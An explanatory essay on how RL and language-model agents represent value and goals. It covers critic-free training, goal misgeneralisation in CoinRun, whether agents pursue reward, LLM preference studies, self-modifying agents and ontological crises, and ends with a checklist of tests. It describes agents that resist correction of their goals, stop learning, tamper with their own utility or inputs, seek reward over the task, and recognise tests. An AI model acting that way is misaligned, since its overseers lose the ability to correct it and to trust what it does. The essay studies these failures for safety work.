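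These experiments used a small model and responses of at most 32,000 tokens, and the methods with critics used more computing power than the group-average method. For many long-term goals, such as keeping an orchard alive for fifty seasons, there is also no known correct answer to show the critic.

### Whether agents need an explicit value function

A good critic can apply what it learns from one attempt to another, and it can judge an attempt before it ends. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that agents could therefore learn from long tasks that are still running. A critic can also be useful after training. Sareen, Moss and colleagues argue in *Putting the Value Back in RL* that methods that drop the value function lose a way to check the model's answers while the model is in use.

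The case for estimating value is strongest when outcomes arrive very late. GRPO needs several finished attempts at the same task. Eight attempts to order saplings are easy to run, but eight attempts to keep an orchard alive for fifty seasons would need eight orchards and fifty years, or a trustworthy simulator. Without either, the agent needs some estimate of how well it is doing before the outcome is known.

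Critic-free training works well on the tasks that researchers use. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GACA reports 98.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 83.6 on WebShop, almost the same as SCALE's 97.4 and 83.8. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VICT reports 81.7 per cent on WebShop, compared with SCALE's 78.1.

These figures come from different test procedures, so small differences between them mean little. The GACA paper reports results from one trained model of each size, using the checkpoint that did best in validation for ALFWorld, while SCALE's figures are averages over three runs. The papers on HCAPO, GACA and SCALE all give the same GRPO scores, 77.6 and 66.1 per cent, and the GACA paper cites an earlier publication as their source. The large gains over GRPO may therefore all be measured against the same few GRPO runs.

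An ordinary critic may also add little to GRPO. *Hista and Numca* reports that PPO's critics degenerate towards a rough group average. If so, training a second network produces roughly the same baseline that GRPO already calculates from its rewards. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to requiring the critic to produce its estimate in one go, and propose generative critics instead.

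An agent without a separate critic may still contain an estimate of value. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* describes a method that derives a baseline from the acting model's internal states, without using a second network. A model trained with GRPO may also form such an estimate if it helps the model choose its next action, although GRPO does not train it to do so.

A separate value function is therefore useful but not necessary for tasks of a few dozen steps that an agent can easily repeat. Whether it becomes necessary for goals that take years is unknown, because none of these experiments comes close to that length.

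### Finishing a task and keeping a goal

Language-model agents can already complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. In May 2026, it reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, says it is contested whether such measurements carry over to messier work outside benchmarks.

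A time horizon also doesn't show how a model represents value. A model might finish a 16-hour task because it predicts the results of its actions well, has learned good working habits, or runs within software that keeps it on task.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in a task from whether a system keeps information between sessions. An agent can carry out a long task and then start the next one with no memory of it. To keep a goal across tasks, an agent must both remember the goal and let it affect how it does each task. An agent managing an orchard might successfully order saplings, file an insurance claim and negotiate a timber contract, but still ruin the orchard because the contract allows the buyer to fell every tree.

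The experiments on HCAPO, FOCUS, SCALE and privileged critics measure only whether an agent finishes a task. FOCUS carries summaries through one attempt of at most 48 or 80 turns, depending on the benchmark. GACA allows at most 50 steps for household tasks and 15 for shopping tasks, and SCALE allows at most 10 for AppWorld and BFCL-v4 tasks. The next attempt starts afresh, and the reward doesn't depend on what the agent left behind.

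This limits what even a perfect critic can learn. If two timber contracts both satisfy the scoring program and one destroys the orchard ten years later, both receive a score of 1, so a perfect critic would value them equally. To test whether an agent keeps a long-term goal, researchers would have to give it many tasks in one lasting environment and score the state of that environment at the end. Some of the tasks would have to be easier to complete by damaging the environment.

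## Checking what the agent values and keeping it stable

Suppose that in every training orchard, the trees were alive if the fence was sound, and deer had killed them if it had fallen. One critic values an orchard at 10 if its trees are alive, another values it at 10 if its fence is standing, and both value it at 0 otherwise. Both critics make the same correct predictions on the training records, so neither the TD loss nor a comparison with actual returns can distinguish them. They differ when the agent meets a sound fence around dead trees. The second critic still values this orchard at 10, and an agent that follows it will spend its time mending fences.

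The reward was correct throughout, and more records of the same kind would not help find the fault. To find it, someone has to test the agent with the trees separated from the fence.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. An agent that loses its skills may have accidents, but a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage.

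Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the right end. It still collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

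Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. The amount of variety an agent needs differs between tasks, though. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in or near the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of long-term goals. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. An orchard agent trained in a dry region might similarly keep filling reservoirs in a wet one.

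*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a method called ACE learned to go for the coin after further training on the changed levels without reward information. That agent had seen the changed levels, so the result doesn't show that it would cope with a change nobody had anticipated.

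Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic separately, comparing its values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, even though the reward was for the coin. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stayed there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall and continued to the right all 114 times it reached it. An engineer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

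### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

According to an influential 2022 argument, trained agents do not generally pursue reward. The argument concerns methods such as PPO, where the training algorithm uses reward to change the network from outside. Suppose an operator presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those concern litter and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. If it wants a clean floor, it may even avoid pressing the button because it foresees that doing so would train it to care about the button instead.

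Training favours agents that earn a lot of reward, but those agents need not value reward itself, because training equally favours pursuing anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Some theorems guarantee that learning converges on a reward-maximising policy, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough, which could destroy a physical robot.

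The argument is weaker for agents that search. In the online discussion *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, a commenter points out that tree search maximises reward directly, and that AlphaGo-style agents combine it with networks trained on its results. The same applies to any planner that scores its plans with a reward model. If the model correctly predicts that pressing the button brings reward, a plan to press it gets a high score.

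An agent that understands its own training is another difficult case. If it already thinks about reward when it chooses an action, and the action succeeds, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Language models can learn about reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. The argument's proponent later admitted to missing this possibility. An agent trained on mazes, poems and computer programs may also find that reward is one of the few things its tasks have in common. Any resulting desire for reward could be weak, as in Byrnes's brain-like design, where an agent might want reward, other things being equal, but would not sacrifice everything else for it.

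The argument shows that an engineer can't infer an agent's goal from the reward used to train it, but it leaves open the possibility that reward becomes the goal. The most direct test is to make the orchard agent choose between having its meter record full reward while nobody tends the trees and tending the trees while the meter is off. An agent that reliably chooses the first option is pursuing reward, whether or not anyone can find a representation of reward inside it. Choosing the second is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because the agent may have recognised the test.

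### Reading a goal off a value function

Even a perfectly accurate value function reveals only part of a goal. Consider an agent with three states. From *start* it can go to *left* or *right*, and it then stays there for ever. Leave out rewards and discounting, so that each state is worth as much as the best the agent can expect from its next move:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For left, this reduces to V(left) = V(left), which is true of any number. The value of right can also be any number. But the value of start must be the larger of the two. If left is worth 5 and right is worth 3, start is worth 5 and the agent goes left.

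Only the values of left and right therefore carry information about the goal, because the value of start follows from them and the available moves. Raising V(right) to 6 gives the agent a different goal, and V(start) must then rise to 6 as well. Raising only V(start) to 7 doesn't give the agent a new goal, because the three numbers no longer satisfy the equation.

Larger environments make the goal ambiguous in several ways, including through loops. Suppose the agent can walk back and forth between an east room and a west room, and can leave the west room for a state called "left", which is worth 5. The two rooms must have the same value, which must be at least 5. If it is exactly 5, the agent might value walking back and forth forever at 5 or at nothing, since it can always leave. If it is 8, the agent must prefer to keep walking, but its values don't reveal whether it likes the east room,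 the west room or walking between them. The goal is also ambiguous in an endless chain, where each state leads only to the next, because every state has the same value and no final state explains it.

Discounting adds another ambiguity, because we can't tell from a value alone whether the agent is patient. Suppose a critic values constant tending at 10. This fits a reward of 1 per season with γ at 0.9, 5 with γ at 0.5, or 0.1 with γ at 0.99.

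A learned critic also makes errors. If it assigns 5 to left, 3 to right and 6 to start, the extra 1 at start may be an error, or the agent may value being at start. An engineer can investigate by blocking the way to left. If the critic's estimates reflect the change, any part of start's value above 3 did not come from left or right.

Observing behaviour has similar limits. Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction between two ways behaviour can fail to identify a reward function. In the first, two reward functions always lead to the same choices, as when one doubles all the rewards of the other. No experiment on behaviour can tell them apart, and usually nobody needs to. In the second, the reward functions lead to the same choices only in the situations observed so far, as with the coin and the wall, and a new situation can tell them apart.

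They also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing any goal. The test compares how probable the agent's path is if it is heading for some goal with how probable the path is under an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation was feasible because each possible goal was a single square, but listing every goal an orchard agent might have is much harder.

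### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of written outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made them choose one from each pair. They used 500 outcomes, presented pairs in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. The study covered 18 open and 5 proprietary models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it describes systems well behind today's.

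The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such a formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the more coherent the preferences are.

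Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose.

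To test whether models value gambles by their expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results. A coin toss between $100 and nothing, for example, should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election. But the fitted utilities depend on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which may not measure how much better it considers that outcome.

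The models' utilities were less closely linked to their actions. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer just over 60 per cent of the time.

### Time preferences and the stability of answers

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year gives money received in a year a weight of 0.5. They excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbola, and a hyperbola generally fitted the larger models' weights better than constant discounting did.

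The shape of the discount curve matters most for long delays. If an outcome one year away has a weight of 0.5, constant discounting gives an outcome five years away a weight of 0.03, but a simple hyperbola gives it 0.17. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

The experiment doesn't show that these models would abandon their plans, like the agent that meant to wait for 15 and then took 10. It measured every delay from the same present, so the results could also come from weights fixed to calendar dates, which would not cause reversals. To detect a reversal, researchers would have to ask about the same two dates again as those dates approach. Choices about imaginary money may also reflect what people write about money, and be weak evidence of how a model weighs the results of its own work.

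The stability of the other preferences is also open to dispute. In their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers found that the utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the wording or labels, or placed the questions after long software logs.

However, utilities can correlate highly across wordings even when many pairs of outcomes switch order. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two wordings then give utilities with a correlation of about 0.92. But if two outcomes differ by only 0.2, each wording ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. The list ranges from a kayak to an asteroid impact, so a model can rank most of it consistently and still be unreliable on the close choices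 an orchard owner cares about.

The order of the options also affects the answers. On pairs where the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B, whichever outcome carried that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. They found that averaging over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. That supports their interpretation, but a model that had never formed a view on the pair could produce the same pattern.

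Training can also change a model's stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with a language model and trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of its choices. The trained model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but it gave its highest-utility answer to only 30.0 per cent of open questions, down from 36.6 per cent. Its stated preferences therefore moved closer to the assembly's without becoming a better predictor of what it would choose freely.

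### An agent that can rewrite its utility function

An agent with the right goal may not keep it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose actions can include replacing their own utility function or policy. In one example, a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how its value function treats the change.

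Suppose tending the orchard has a utility of 0.8 per season and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so tending it forever is worth 8. The agent could instead tend it this season and rewrite its utility function to return 1 in every situation. It would then stop caring about the trees. Suppose it would let them die before the next season.

| Value function | Which utility function judges the future | Who chooses later actions in the calculation | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
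|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | The present policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The policy the agent will have after the change | 8 | 0.8 |

The *hedonistic* agent rewrites its goal because it judges outcomes by the satisfaction its later self will report. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting utility permanently to the maximum is always optimal for such an agent, and warn that it might then care only about surviving to enjoy that utility. The *ignorant* agent wrongly assumes that it will tend the trees even if it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to changing its goal and may ruin it by accident. The *realistic* agent foresees that it would neglect the trees if it changed its goal, judges that outcome by its present goal, and keeps its utility function unchanged.

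In 2012, Hibbard proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result: if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. The designer doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

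The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by entering a delusion box. And a realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if that function is wrong. If the orchard's owner forgot to include wildlife and later tries to add it, the agent has a reason to resist. If its designers meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it has a reason to stop learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers its utility in the short run.

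Mazeika and colleagues found a weak parallel in language models. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. The researchers stress that this is not evidence that the models actively resist change.

### When the world model changes

An agent can keep its utility function intact and still lose its goal, because the function refers to things in the agent's world model. *Values*, a short introduction to how agents represent what they want, warns that there may be no sensible way to update the function when the model changes. De Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new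 model no longer treats atoms as clearly defined objects. A goal defined on sensor readings would survive the change, but it would bring back the problem of the sticker.

He proposes translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or a mixture of several, and applying the old utility function to the result. Without using the names of states, he searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the sensors show. He scores the candidates by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch.

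De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends correctly and treated the new middle place as a roughly equal mix of the two old inner places. The goal remained at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

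The orchard is a harder test. In the old model, the trees are either standing, with utility 1, or stripped, with utility 0. Tending leaves either state unchanged, stripping always leads to the stripped state, and the sensor reads "healthy" or "bare".

Now suppose the agent learns that some orchards are plastic. Plastic trees look healthy, stay in place when the agent tends them and disappear when it strips them. They match the old standing state in every respect that the method compares, so the best translation gives them a utility of 1, the same as living trees.

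Suppose instead that the new state is an orchard with dead roots, which looks healthy now but will be bare next season. It gives the same sensor reading as the standing state but has the same future as the stripped one. If the translation treats it as standing with probability p, the reading adds −ln p to the mismatch and the effect of tending adds −ln(1 − p). The total is lowest at p = 1/2, so the dying orchard has a utility of 0.5.

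If the agent can also leave the trees idle, and doing so has the same effects as tending them, the second term counts twice. The best p and the utility then both fall to 1/3. The value of a dying orchard therefore depends on how many actions the model contains, which has nothing to do with what the owner wanted.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and offers it as a starting point. An agent could ask its owner about any state whose translation is mixed, such as the dying orchard, but it would not ask about the plastic trees, because their translation is certain. A realistic agent would protect the mistaken goal, so the owner needs to check the translation before the agent is able to resist correction.

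### A checklist of tests

A designer can test for each of these failures, preferably before deployment and again after any retraining or major change to the world model.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the goal from its usual signs, as with a sound fence around dead trees | That the agent pursues the sign | That it would ignore signs nobody thought of |
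| Add or remove the goal from otherwise identical scenes and compare the critic's values | What the critic responds to | What the policy will do |
| Let the agent go past the point the critic values most | That the policy and critic favour different things | Which of them is closer to the intended goal, unless the test also includes that goal |
| Supply far more of a useful means than the agent needs | That it pursues the means as an end | That it treats every other means properly |
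| Offer reward without the task, and the task without reward | That it pursues reward | That it doesn't, if it may have recognised the test |
| Ask for choices in both orders and several wordings | Which stated preferences are consistent | Whether the agent acts on them |
| Offer the same two dated outcomes again as the dates approach | Whether its time preferences reverse | How it weighs delays longer than the test |
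| Offer a harmless imitation of access to its own utility function | Whether it tries to change its goal | Whether the goal is right, or whether it would accept a correction |
| Offer a correction to its goal | Whether it accepts this one | Whether it would accept one that matters more to it |
| Add new states to its world model, such as plastic trees, and inspect their utilities | Where the translated goal goes wrong | How it will translate discoveries that nobody has made yet |
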